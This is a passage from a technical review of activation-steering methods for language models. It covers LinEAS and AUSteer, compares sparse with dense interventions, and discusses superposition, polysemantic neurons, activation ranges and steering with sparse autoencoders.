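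An ordinary gradient step would make unimportant changes small but rarely exactly zero. LinEAS therefore follows each gradient step with soft-thresholding, which moves every ω − 1 and every b towards zero by a fixed amount τ and stops at zero:

new value = sign(old value) × max(|old value| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.05, a scale of 1.30 becomes 1.25, and a scale of 1.03 becomes exactly 1. The group part then shrinks all of a layer's changes together by a similar rule, and sets them all to zero if they are small enough overall. A neuron stays in the support only if the gradient keeps moving its scale or shift away from neutral faster than the threshold moves it back.

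This selects neurons differently from the AUROC rankings that Suau and colleagues use. It keeps a neuron if changing it helps align activations across the model, whether or not the neuron is a good detector of toxicity. The loss doesn't measure damage to other abilities. In the three-neuron example, the penalty would drop the two shifts of 0.5 because they achieve little relative to the penalty they add, and it would keep the shift of 2 even if the first neuron were also essential for arithmetic.

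### Cutting the support from 100 percent to 1 percent

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity on Qwen-7B with 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They raised γ from 0 to 0.1 in steps and repeated the sweep with three random seeds. At γ = 0, the intervention changed nearly all the available neurons. After 1,000 training steps, they could change only about 1 percent of those neurons and keep roughly the same reduction in toxicity. Perplexity was also lower and MMLU accuracy higher than when they changed the full set. A repeat with 1,024 sentences in each set gave a similar result when they changed between 1 and 5 percent of the neurons.

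This comes close to the comparison that the minimal-intervention rule calls for, because toxicity stays about level while the number of neurons varies. It is also the best evidence in the paper for the rule. Its weight depends on how much damage there was to repair, which the figures for the dense version make clear:

| Qwen-7B, 32 sentences in each set | Toxic outputs, ordinary prompts | Toxic outputs, provocative prompts | Perplexity | MMLU |
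|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.92% | 25.16% | 10.67 | 74.26% |
| ITI | 2.97% | 20.68% | 9.56 | 74.20% |
| Lin-AcT | 2.25% | 16.04% | 10.77 | 73.56% |
| LinEAS without sparsity | 1.88% | 15.39% | 10.83 | 73.56% |

ITI (inference-time intervention) is an older method that trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, then shifts activations along the direction the classifier finds. All three methods in the table are dense wherever they act.

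Dense LinEAS raised perplexity by 0.16, less than the standard deviation between runs (0.25), and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.7 points. A sparse version that did no harm would therefore improve on it by 0.16 in perplexity and 0.7 points in accuracy. ITI changed every neuron and still brought perplexity below that of the unsteered model, though it also removed less toxicity, so a dense intervention doesn't have to damage the model.

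The toxicity measurement is also somewhat imprecise. Each run uses 1,000 ordinary prompts, so 1.88 percent is about 19 toxic outputs, and a rise to 24 would be hard to tell from chance. The provocative prompts are a better check because there are 2,546 of them and several hundred lead to toxic outputs.

A more serious complication is that soft-thresholding removes some neurons from the intervention and also shrinks the changes to the rest, as when the scale of 1.30 became 1.25. Statisticians usually correct for this shrinkage by refitting, which means training the remaining parameters further without the penalty. Rodríguez and colleagues saw no improvement from refitting and left it out. Their 1 percent intervention may therefore change each neuron less than the dense one does, as well as changing fewer neurons, and either difference could explain the lower perplexity. Testing a dense intervention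 at reduced strength would help separate the two explanations. They vary the strength in their image-generation experiments, by mixing the steered activation with the original one, but they report no such comparison for toxicity.

The length of training also mattered. The interventions barely reduced toxicity after 100 steps, and after 10,000 steps they began to harm the model's general abilities, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The number of neurons is therefore only one of several factors that determine the damage.

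Results on DeepSeek-7B make the same point with the number of neurons held fixed. Here three methods change every neuron at the outputs of the same normalisation steps, again with 32 sentences in each set:

| DeepSeek-7B | Toxic outputs, ordinary prompts | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.30% | 8.49 | 48.31% |
| ITI | 7.23% | 8.85 | 45.82% |
| Lin-AcT | 5.62% | 9.37 | 45.95% |
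| LinEAS without sparsity | 2.30% | 8.38 | 48.13% |

Two of the methods made the model more toxic and worse at exam questions, while LinEAS roughly halved toxicity with almost no side effects. ITI and Lin-AcT do much better when applied to attention outputs, so the table understates how well they can work. Still, it shows that side effects can differ more between methods that change the same neurons than they did between sparse and dense interventions in Qwen-7B.

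### Two concepts at once

Changing fewer neurons should also make it easier to combine interventions. If one map adds football to a model's output and another adds night, an experimenter might hope to get a football match at night by applying both. But the second map learned its scales and shifts from ordinary activations, and it now receives activations that the first map has altered. Sparse maps should overlap less. If each map changes its own unrelated 1 percent of the neurons, the second changes only about 1 percent of the neurons that the first has changed.

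Rodríguez and colleagues tried this on Gemma2-2B with five concepts: day, night, elephant, football and fishing. For each concept they learned a map from 50 generic sentences to 50 sentences that contained the concept. They then applied the maps in pairs, generated 200 continuations of "Once upon a time" for each pair, and had another language model judge which concepts appeared.

| Method | Both concepts in the same text |
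|---|---|
| Lin-AcT | 0.013 |
| LinEAS without sparsity | 0.16 |
| LinEAS with both penalties | 0.19 |
| Asking for both concepts in the prompt | 0.17 |

The sparse version is about 15 times as likely as Lin-AcT to produce both concepts, but most of that gain comes from joint training across layers. Joint training raised the probability from 0.013 to 0.16 without restricting which neurons were changed. Sparsity added the remaining 0.03, or 17 percent of the total gain, bringing the probability to 0.19.

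For example, with elephant and fishing as the concepts, the judge found both in 2 of the 200 texts from Lin-AcT, and those two are barely grammatical. It found both in 25 of the texts from sparse LinEAS. In one of these, a man fishing in a river gives a thirsty baby elephant some water.

Applied alone, Lin-AcT's maps were stronger, producing their concept with an average probability of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for LinEAS without sparsity and slightly less with sparsity. A weaker push may be part of why LinEAS maps combine better, since two moderate pushes are less likely than two strong ones to drive activations out of their normal range. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

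There is also reason to doubt that sparsity helped by keeping the two maps apart. When the group penalty was strong, the maps for all five concepts concentrated their changes in the same few layers. That should make collisions more frequent, yet the version with the group penalty combined best. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the concentration itself may help. If the maps for elephants and night-time both change the same layers, the selection may be finding neurons that easily affect the model's output, which need not be neurons that store anything about elephants.

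### AUSteer and its hundred activations

LinEAS begins with every neuron and prices most of them out. AUSteer, from Feng and colleagues, ranks the neurons first and never changes more than 100. It changes the coordinates that scale the columns of a weight matrix:

W x = x₁ × (column 1) + x₂ × (column 2) + …

The reason for choosing among the columns, as before, is that each promotes its own set of output tokens.

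To illustrate this, the researchers took one attention head in layer 27 of the chat version of Llama 2 7B and multiplied single coordinates by increasing factors, up to 100,000. As the factor grew, the model's predictions settled on a fixed distribution of tokens, and the distributions for coordinates 44 and 84 moved apart. This is weaker support for single coordinates than it appears, because an enormous push along any direction, including an arbitrary dense vector, will swamp the rest of the residual stream and make the output settle on a distribution that depends on the direction.

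AUSteer ranks coordinates using pairs of examples that share a question, one with the correct answer and the other with a wrong one. For each pair, it subtracts a coordinate's activation on the wrong version from its activation on the correct one and keeps only the sign. The coordinate's score is the share of positive signs or the share of negative signs, whichever is larger. If five pairs give differences of +0.4, +0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.6, four of the five signs are positive, so the score is 0.8. Counting signs makes scores comparable between layers, whereas raw differences tend to grow with depth because the activations do. The score is related to the AUROC but compares only the two examples in each pair.

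With 1,000 pairs, uninformative coordinates score close to 0.5. The highest score among 131,072 of them would be about 0.57, so chance does not explain a score of 0.7 or 0.8.

The strength of the change depends on the score and on the current activation. If positive signs dominate with share r, AUSteer replaces x by

x + α × r × x

and if negative signs dominate, it subtracts α × r × x instead. The constant α is the same for all coordinates. Multiplying makes the change adapt to the input, since a coordinate that is nearly inactive on the current sentence hardly moves.

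The changes to active coordinates are very large. Tuned values of α run from 8 to 100, depending on the task and model. With α = 15 and r = 0.8, an activation of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 12 × 0.2 = 2.6, 13 times its original value. Subtracting instead gives −2.2. Feng and colleagues say the update preserves the sign, but by their formula, subtracting does so only when α × r is below 1, and none of their tuned values is that low. AUSteer changes few coordinates, but it may move each one much further than a dense method moves any coordinate.

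### One coordinate against a whole head

The paper's most striking claim is that steering one coordinate of a head can raise accuracy more than steering the whole head. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the unsteered Llama 2 chat model answered 70.52 percent correctly. Feng and colleagues then steered the layer-27 head, which has 128 coordinates. ITI, which shifts the whole head, reached 71.56 percent. SADI, a more recent method that selects components by the size of their activation differences and then rescales them, reached 73.70 percent. The researchers also steered every fourth coordinate individually. Some lowered accuracy and some had no effect, but coordinate 84 alone raised it to 74.53 percent. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones lowered it. Other heads and feed-forward outputs had the same mixture of helpful, harmful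 and neutral coordinates.

The researchers tried 32 coordinates and report the best, coordinate 84, which they apparently chose by its accuracy on the 3,270 test questions. Comparing it with a whole head would be fair if they had chosen it on one set of questions and tested it on another, but they describe no such split.

A rough calculation shows how much picking the best of 32 coordinates could inflate the result. If steering any one coordinate changed 200 answers, each as likely to become right as wrong, the net change would typically be about 14 questions in either direction, and the best of the 32 would be about 29 questions ahead by luck. Luck could therefore explain all of coordinate 84's 27-question lead over SADI, but it cannot easily explain its 131-question lead over the unsteered model. Steering one coordinate improves BoolQ accuracy, but there is only weak evidence that it works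 better than steering the whole head.

The improvement may also have little to do with understanding the questions. In the researchers' printed example, the right answer is "yes", and steering coordinate 84 makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If steering did this for every question, it would raise accuracy whenever the unsteered model answered "no" too often. Separate accuracy figures for the "yes" questions and the "no" questions would show whether this explains the improvement.

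A score of 74.53 percent is also not especially high for a dense method. Contrastive activation addition, which changes all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream at its layer, scored 74.98 percent on the same questions. The full version of AUSteer, which changes up to 100 coordinates, scored 76.27 percent.

### What the controls separate

In the main comparison, AUSteer had the highest average accuracy over five sets of common-sense and mathematics questions on all three models that Feng and colleagues tested most thoroughly. They tuned the number of coordinates and α for each task, and again they don't say whether they used separate questions for tuning. This is less of a concern here because, on Llama 2, tuning on only 100 validation examples gave an average of 61.03 percent, compared with 61.34 percent for the full search and 59.49 percent for SADI.

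On the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B, they also replaced parts of AUSteer one at a time. Placing those results beside the dense methods shows how much each part contributes:

| Intervention on Gemma2-9B | Coordinates changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.21% |
| AUSteer with randomly chosen coordinates | up to 100 | 79.08% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 3,584 | 81.11% |
| ITI | 256 in each selected head | 81.17% |
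| AUSteer with a constant shift instead of scaling | up to 100 | 82.05% |
| SADI | 256 in each selected head | 82.05% |
| AUSteer with SADI's way of ranking | up to 100 | 83.12% |
| AUSteer | up to 100 | 83.96% |

Steering random coordinates gained 0.87 points, compared with AUSteer's total gain of 5.75. So the choice of coordinates matters, and changing only a few is not enough by itself. This agrees with the random control that Suau and colleagues ran for AurA.

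The table provides less evidence on whether changing a few coordinates is better than changing many. When AUSteer keeps its coordinates but shifts them by a constant amount, as ITI does, it loses its lead over SADI but stays about 0.9 points ahead of the two methods that also add a constant vector. This second comparison is the closest in the table to isolating the effect of sparsity, and the difference is small for an average over five test sets, two of which have only 300 and 355 questions.

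Feng and colleagues tested this more directly by increasing the number of coordinates AUSteer changed in Llama 2 and measuring accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Accuracy was 82.8 percent with fewer than 100 coordinates, 77.2 percent with 200 and 73.2 percent with 500. With 1,000, it fell to 70.8 percent, the same as without steering, and it stayed near that level up to 10,000. They conclude that steering should be limited to the useful coordinates because the others add noise.

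The conclusion holds for AUSteer's own update. But on the same questions, contrastive activation addition changed 4,096 coordinates and scored 75.2 percent, about 5 points more than AUSteer did when changing a similar number. SADI, which changes 128 coordinates in every head it selects, scored 78.8 percent. Evidently, adding a modest vector to thousands of coordinates works reasonably well but multiplying that many by large factors works badly, so the decline comes at least partly from the type of update rather than the number of coordinates.

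Another of their experiments casts doubt on the premise that changing uninformative neurons cannot help. They damped the coordinates with the lowest scores, searching for the best number of coordinates and the best damping factor. Accuracy rose from 70.52 to 73.36 percent on BoolQ, and from 50.91 to 53.12 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, where AUSteer reached 53.28. COPA improved by less than a point. These are the best results of a search, so they overstate the method's benefit. Still, gains of 2 or 3 points suggest either that the ranking misses coordinates that matter, or that damping irrelevant ones gives the relevant ones more influence. In either case, changing the neurons that a sparse method leaves alone could have helped.

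All of these scores measure the behaviour that the intervention was meant to improve. Feng and colleagues call dense steering "overly intrusive", but their evidence is the number of coordinates it changes and its lower accuracy on the target task. They don't report how well a model steered for COPA does arithmetic, or how its perplexity on ordinary text changes. The closest they come to measuring side effects is a human rating, from 1 to 5, of fluency and diversity on the two text-generation tasks. AUSteer scored 0.1 or 0.2 above SADI on each model. On Gemma2-9B, it scored 4.3, while a method that adds a dense vector built from SAE directions scored 4.4.

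The researchers found that the coordinates chosen for one task are almost never chosen for another, and they take this as a sign of specialisation. If they are right, a model steered for COPA should still do arithmetic as well as before. But the selected coordinates are only the top 100 or fewer for each task, and a coordinate just below the cut-off for arithmetic could still matter a great deal for arithmetic. Running each steered model on the other six tasks would have tested the prediction.

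## The view that concepts are spread across many neurons

The case for sparse steering requires that mostly different neurons control different concepts. The rival view is that each concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts. If so, changing one neuron affects every concept it contributes to, and steering along the concept's direction may cause fewer side effects even though it changes every neuron.

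### More concepts than neurons

One reason to expect concepts to be spread across many neurons is that a model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks then represent concepts as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition, and showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. Others had already speculated about superposition, but most later work starts from this paper's toy model.

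The toy model receives a list x of n numbers, one for each concept, where zero means that the concept is absent. It compresses them into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstructs the original list:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of concept i in h. The second line recovers each concept's value by taking the dot product of h with that concept's direction, adding an offset from the list b, and replacing negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring y close to x.

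In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the model five concepts of unequal importance and only two neurons. When the concepts were present in most inputs, the model represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80 percent of the inputs, the model kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

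The survey by Shi and colleagues explains the benefit with an even smaller case, in which two concepts share one neuron. The first concept raises the neuron's value by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both seem absent. If each concept independently appears in 1 percent of inputs, both appear together in 1 in 10,000 inputs, and the average squared error is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002. Reserving the neuron for one concept and ignoring the other gives an average squared error of 0.01, 50 times as large. If each concept appears in more than half of the inputs, reserving the neuron gives the smaller error.

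### Nearly perpendicular directions

Many more concepts can share the same neurons when vectors have thousands of coordinates. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension.

The overlap of two directions is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. To find the typical overlap of two random directions in d dimensions, let the first lie along the first axis. The overlap is then simply the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical overlap is

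1/√d

For d = 4,096, as in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Large overlaps are extremely rare. 100,000 random directions form about 5 billion pairs, and on average fewer than one of those pairs would overlap by more than 0.1.

Reading one concept from such a vector therefore also picks up about 1.6 percent of every other active concept, with a random sign. If 20 other concepts are active at strength 1, the total error is typically √20/64 = 0.07, which a later non-linear function can filter out. If 1,000 are active, the error is about 0.49 and the reading is nearly useless, so superposition works only because most concepts are absent from any given text.

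Superposition is also a matter of degree. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model with equally important concepts and describes an intermediate regime in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions but still drops some.

### Two concepts on two neurons

As the previous section noted, a small shift in one neuron can cancel the side effect of a larger shift in another. This can happen when each concept's direction involves both neurons. Suppose concept A has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and concept B has the direction (0.6, −0.8). The amount of each concept in an activation vector is the vector's dot product with that concept's direction. We want to raise A by 1.

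| Shift | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Along A's direction: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 |
| First neuron only: (1.25, 0) | 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 | 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 |
| Second neuron only: (0, 1.67) | 1.67 × 0.6 = 1 | −1.67 × 0.8 = −1.33 |

The dense shift leaves B unchanged. The first neuron is the better detector of A, so a method that picks one neuron would choose it, but steering only that neuron moves B three quarters as much as it moves A.

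The concepts in this example don't line up with the neurons, but there is no superposition, since there are two concepts, two neurons and no overlap between the directions. Raising A by 1 while keeping B fixed means satisfying two equations, which generally takes two adjustable neurons. By the same reasoning, raising one concept while keeping 99 others exactly fixed takes about 100 adjustable neurons. None of the sparse methods described so far solves for such a combination of changes.

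The effect can be much larger when a concept's direction is spread across thousands of neurons. The next table assumes that all concepts have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and that an intervention raises one concept by 1. A sparse intervention here changes only the neurons with the largest entries in that concept's direction.

| Neurons changed | Length of the shift | Typical change in an unrelated concept |
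|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| 2,048 | 1.04 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.038 |
| 1 | about 17 | 0.27 |

Dropping half of the neurons has almost no effect, because the dropped entries are so small. Steering with 100 neurons more than doubles the disturbance to every other concept, and steering with one makes it 17 times as large. Later layers can filter out small disturbances, but one of 0.27 may be too large.

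The table is biased toward dense steering in one respect, because it covers only the case where the experimenter knows the concept's exact direction. When the steering vector is noisy, dropping its small entries also removes noise, so the best number of neurons in practice depends on how this benefit compares with the disadvantage of steering fewer neurons.

The assumption of random directions matters even more. Elhage and colleagues define an intermediate case in which concepts share neurons but each concept's direction has only a few non-zero entries. Shi and colleagues describe a small network that learned such an arrangement. It used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input feature. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. The localisation assumption would be true in a network like this, because a researcher could identify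 a small set of neurons for every feature, but changing those neurons would still affect dozens of other features.

### Special coordinates in the residual stream

The residual stream's coordinates are less likely to be meaningful than feed-forward neurons are, because the stream can be rotated without changing the model's output. Elhage and colleagues therefore prefer not to call these coordinates "neurons".

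Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out from the rest. If the axes were completely arbitrary, none would, because each concept would contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated reports of coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that produced outliers, defined as activations above 6 in absolute value.

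They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so it rises quickly when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of a vector with a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a vector of 1,280 numbers, a single coordinate 20 times the typical size would raise the kurtosis to about 74. The kurtosis of the real activations was far above 3 and fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated them, so the residual stream's own axes were special in some way.

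To find out why, they first changed the normalisation step so that it no longer depended on the choice of axes, but the outliers remained. They then trained models with random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. A transformer therefore doesn't need special axes in the residual stream to work well. By elimination, the researchers suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the choice of axes.

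Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, although the latter took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis, at least in a very small model.

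These results give somewhat more reason to think individual residual-stream neurons are meaningful than the rotation argument alone would. But the experiments only show that certain coordinates have unusually large values, which need not represent any particular concept. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the directions learned by sparse autoencoders align with these outlier coordinates, which would be more relevant. Even so, only 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates are outliers, so this alignment would leave most of the stream unexplained.

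Outliers also cause a practical problem for methods that rank neurons by activation size, since a coordinate that is large for every text will rank highly for every concept. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) tested the effect of masking coordinates of Qwen3-4B's hidden vector at the tokens with extremely large activations. Masking the largest coordinates substantially damaged the model's reasoning, but so did masking random ones. The experiment therefore does not show that the largest coordinates are uniquely important, but size alone was a poor guide to which coordinates could be masked safely.

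### Neurons with several meanings

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are the most direct evidence against the idea that each concept has its own neuron. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

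Elhage and colleagues write that neurons in language models rarely seem to match a single clean property of the input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many neurons match no concept that people would recognise. It describes a project that summarised each neuron by the token sequences that activate it. The summaries predicted activations well in early layers but gradually less well in later ones, even though the models used an activation function that encourages neurons to have a single meaning.

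*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the description of polysemantic neurons. It divides the text that activates a neuron into groups with different meanings, describes each group, and revises the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. The revised descriptions matched those activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. This is expected if the neurons have several meanings, but repeated revision would probably improve the description of any neuron.

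Researchers often label a neuron by looking for a common theme in the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that this can make a neuron appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same neuron could show different themes in different collections of text. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of common text collections. The scores used to identify expert neurons have the same problem, because a neuron may separate 700 football sentences from 700 others almost perfectly and still respond to something else that neither set contains.

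The illusion also occurs with combinations of neurons, so it is a problem for the distributed view too. Shi and colleagues note that random directions produced coherent themes about as often as trained neurons did. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that either a direction or a neuron represents a concept.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends a narrower group of neurons, those that promote one particular next token. These may behave more consistently because their effect on the output is the same in any context. The researchers also drew examples from a varied collection of text, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of that collection. They acknowledge that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest values in only one type of text. The defence is hard to extend to toxicity, which involves many different tokens.

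### What superposition explains in real models

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity researchers observe. Shi and colleagues discuss two others. The concepts may be perpendicular but rotated away from the neurons, as in the example with A and B. Or several concepts may have started near the same neuron by chance, and training left them there even though the network had neurons to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model.

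Some evidence points to superposition in real models. Using sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that respond to a compound word but also to many unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of the same words. They interpret this as superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer holds more concepts than neurons.

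Further evidence comes from how loss changes with model width. Random directions in a space of width m have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and in one toy model the loss falls in proportion to that overlap. Shi and colleagues report that the loss of open-weight language models falls in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. They examined directions only in the final matrix, which produces token scores, so the comparison provides little evidence about the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

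Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. Four years later, superposition remains a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but the evidence is incomplete. The argument against one-neuron steering applies whenever neurons are polysemantic, whether or not superposition is the cause.

### Separate ranges within one neuron

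Someone who accepts that neurons are polysemantic can still defend neuron-level steering by trying to separate the concepts within each neuron. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that different concepts occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation. For example, a neuron's activation might usually be near 2 on sports news and near 4 on business news. An intervention could then act on the neuron only when its activation is in the sports range. Fereidouni and colleagues use a similar rule in GAPS.

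Haider and colleagues studied neurons, meaning coordinates of the hidden state, mainly near the end of the model, in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. The concepts were the classes in five datasets, such as positive and negative film reviews or four kinds of news. They ranked neurons by activation for each class and called a neuron polysemantic if it ranked in the top 30 percent for more than one class. In GPT-2, the top-ranked neurons for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent.

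This overlap may make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. An outlier coordinate would rank highly for both classes regardless of what it encoded. The paper also gives absolute value as an example of a ranking measure. Under that measure, a neuron that encodes only sentiment, with strongly positive values on praise and strongly negative values on complaints, would count as polysemantic too.

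The ranges come from the distribution of each neuron's activations on one class. In Llama, these distributions were close to normal for over 90 percent of neurons in every dataset. The distributions for different classes had different averages and often overlapped little in high-ranking neurons, but they overlapped heavily in low-ranking neurons and in early layers. In some polysemantic neurons they overlapped completely, so no range can separate the concepts.

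NeuronLens, the paper's method, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations on the target concept. To remove the concept, it sets the neuron to zero whenever its value lies between

μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ

and otherwise leaves it alone. If the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.4, the range runs from 1.0 to 3.0, so a value of 2.3 becomes 0 and a value of 4.1 stays.

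An earlier version of the paper compares this with setting the same neurons to zero regardless of their values. For the four kinds of news, the researchers selected 50 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama. The table shows percentage-point changes in classification accuracy for the target class and for the other classes.

| Model and dataset | Target, always zeroed | Others, always zeroed | Target, zeroed in range | Others, zeroed in range |
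|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Both methods reduced accuracy on the target class by nearly the same amount, so their side effects can be compared fairly. The ranges help. In GPT-2 they removed between half and nine tenths of the damage to other classes, and the later version of the paper reports that MMLU scores held steady or improved in most settings. But in Llama, the intervention was still hardly selective, since removing one kind of news lowered accuracy on the other three by 48 to 66 points.

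The benefit of using ranges is also less consistent than these averages suggest. Removing one of the four news classes from GPT-2 lowered its accuracy on the other three by 2.4 points when the neurons were always zeroed and by 8 points when ranges were used. Its average confidence in the correct answer for those three classes fell by 4 points with always zeroing and by 51 with ranges.

The difference between the models may come from their training. Haider and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on these classes and intervened near the end of the network, where fine-tuning probably pushed the classes apart. They used Llama without this fine-tuning, which is closer to how people steer language models.

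A rough calculation shows that ranges protect other concepts well only in neurons that already distinguish the concepts very well. If a neuron's activations on two concepts are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are two standard deviations apart, the neuron separates the concepts with an AUROC of 0.92. That is slightly better than the strongest toxicity experts that Suau and colleagues found, but 69 percent of the neuron's activations on the second concept still fall inside the first concept's range. To spare half of them, the averages must be 2.5 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96.

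The existence of ranges does not favour local concepts either, because the spread-out view also predicts them. If every concept is a direction across many neurons, adding a concept to a text shifts each neuron's average activation by that direction's entry for the neuron. The text's many other concepts each add a small amount, and together these amounts look like normally distributed noise. Each neuron's activations should therefore be roughly normally distributed, with different averages for different concepts, as Haider and colleagues found. The spread-out view predicts the same for the coordinates of a randomly rotated activation vector, so repeating the experiment after a rotation would show whether the neurons' own axes matter.

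The amount of masking also suggests that concepts are spread across many neurons. Masking 30 percent of Llama-3.2-3B's 3,072 hidden-state coordinates affects about 920 neurons in a single layer, a large set for one kind of news. When Haider and colleagues masked increasing shares of GPT-2's neurons by always zeroing them, accuracy on the other classes fell steeply beyond 50 percent. When they changed neurons only within certain activation ranges, that accuracy stayed stable even when the method could act on every neuron in the layer. The rule for when to change a neuron protected the other concepts there, without restricting the intervention to a few neurons.

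## The view that concepts are local in learned or trained-in units

Haider and colleagues dealt with polysemantic neurons by dividing each neuron's activations into ranges. A more radical view is that concepts are local, but in different units from the neurons of a normally trained model. Some researchers learn these units from a trained model, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Others change the training so that the model's own neurons become suitable units.

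### How an SAE rewrites an activation vector

An SAE takes an activation vector x and makes two calculations:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list a, with one activation for each latent. The function σ sets small values to zero. The second line, the decoder, uses a to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of neurons, so x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts both matrices to bring x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of a at zero. It doesn't specify which concepts to find, so researchers label the latents afterwards, usually by looking at the text that activates them.

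The residual stream of Google's Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 neurons at each layer. The public SAEs for this model have 16,384 latents or more, and roughly 100 of them are active on a typical token. If the model stores concepts in superposition, as overlapping directions, an SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

To steer with a latent, the experimenter raises its activation and runs the decoder. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, leave every other latent alone and replace the activation of latent i by

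a_i + s × a_max

where a_max is the activation of the most active latent on that input and s sets the strength. Since nothing else in a has changed, the decoder's output moves by

s × a_max × d_i

where d_i is column i of W_dec. Suppose that a_max is 4, s is 0.5 and d_i is (0.6, −0.64, 0.48). The latent rises by 2, and the three neurons move by 1.2, −1.28 and 0.96.

The intervention is therefore sparse in latents but generally dense in neurons. In Gemma-2 2B, it changes one of 16,384 latents but generally all 2,304 neurons, because training favours zeros in the list of latent activations but not in the decoder's columns. Later layers receive only the neurons, so steering a latent affects them in the same way as adding a steering vector, except that the direction comes from the SAE rather than from the difference between two sets of examples. The learned units offer a better direction. If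 d_i is the direction of one concept, adding it should barely disturb concepts whose directions are nearly perpendicular to it.

Passing the activations through the SAE also introduces an error, because the decoder's output x̂ is never exactly x. The model therefore runs on slightly wrong activations even when s is zero. Adding s × a_max × d_i directly to x avoids this error.

### Do latents separate concepts better than neurons?

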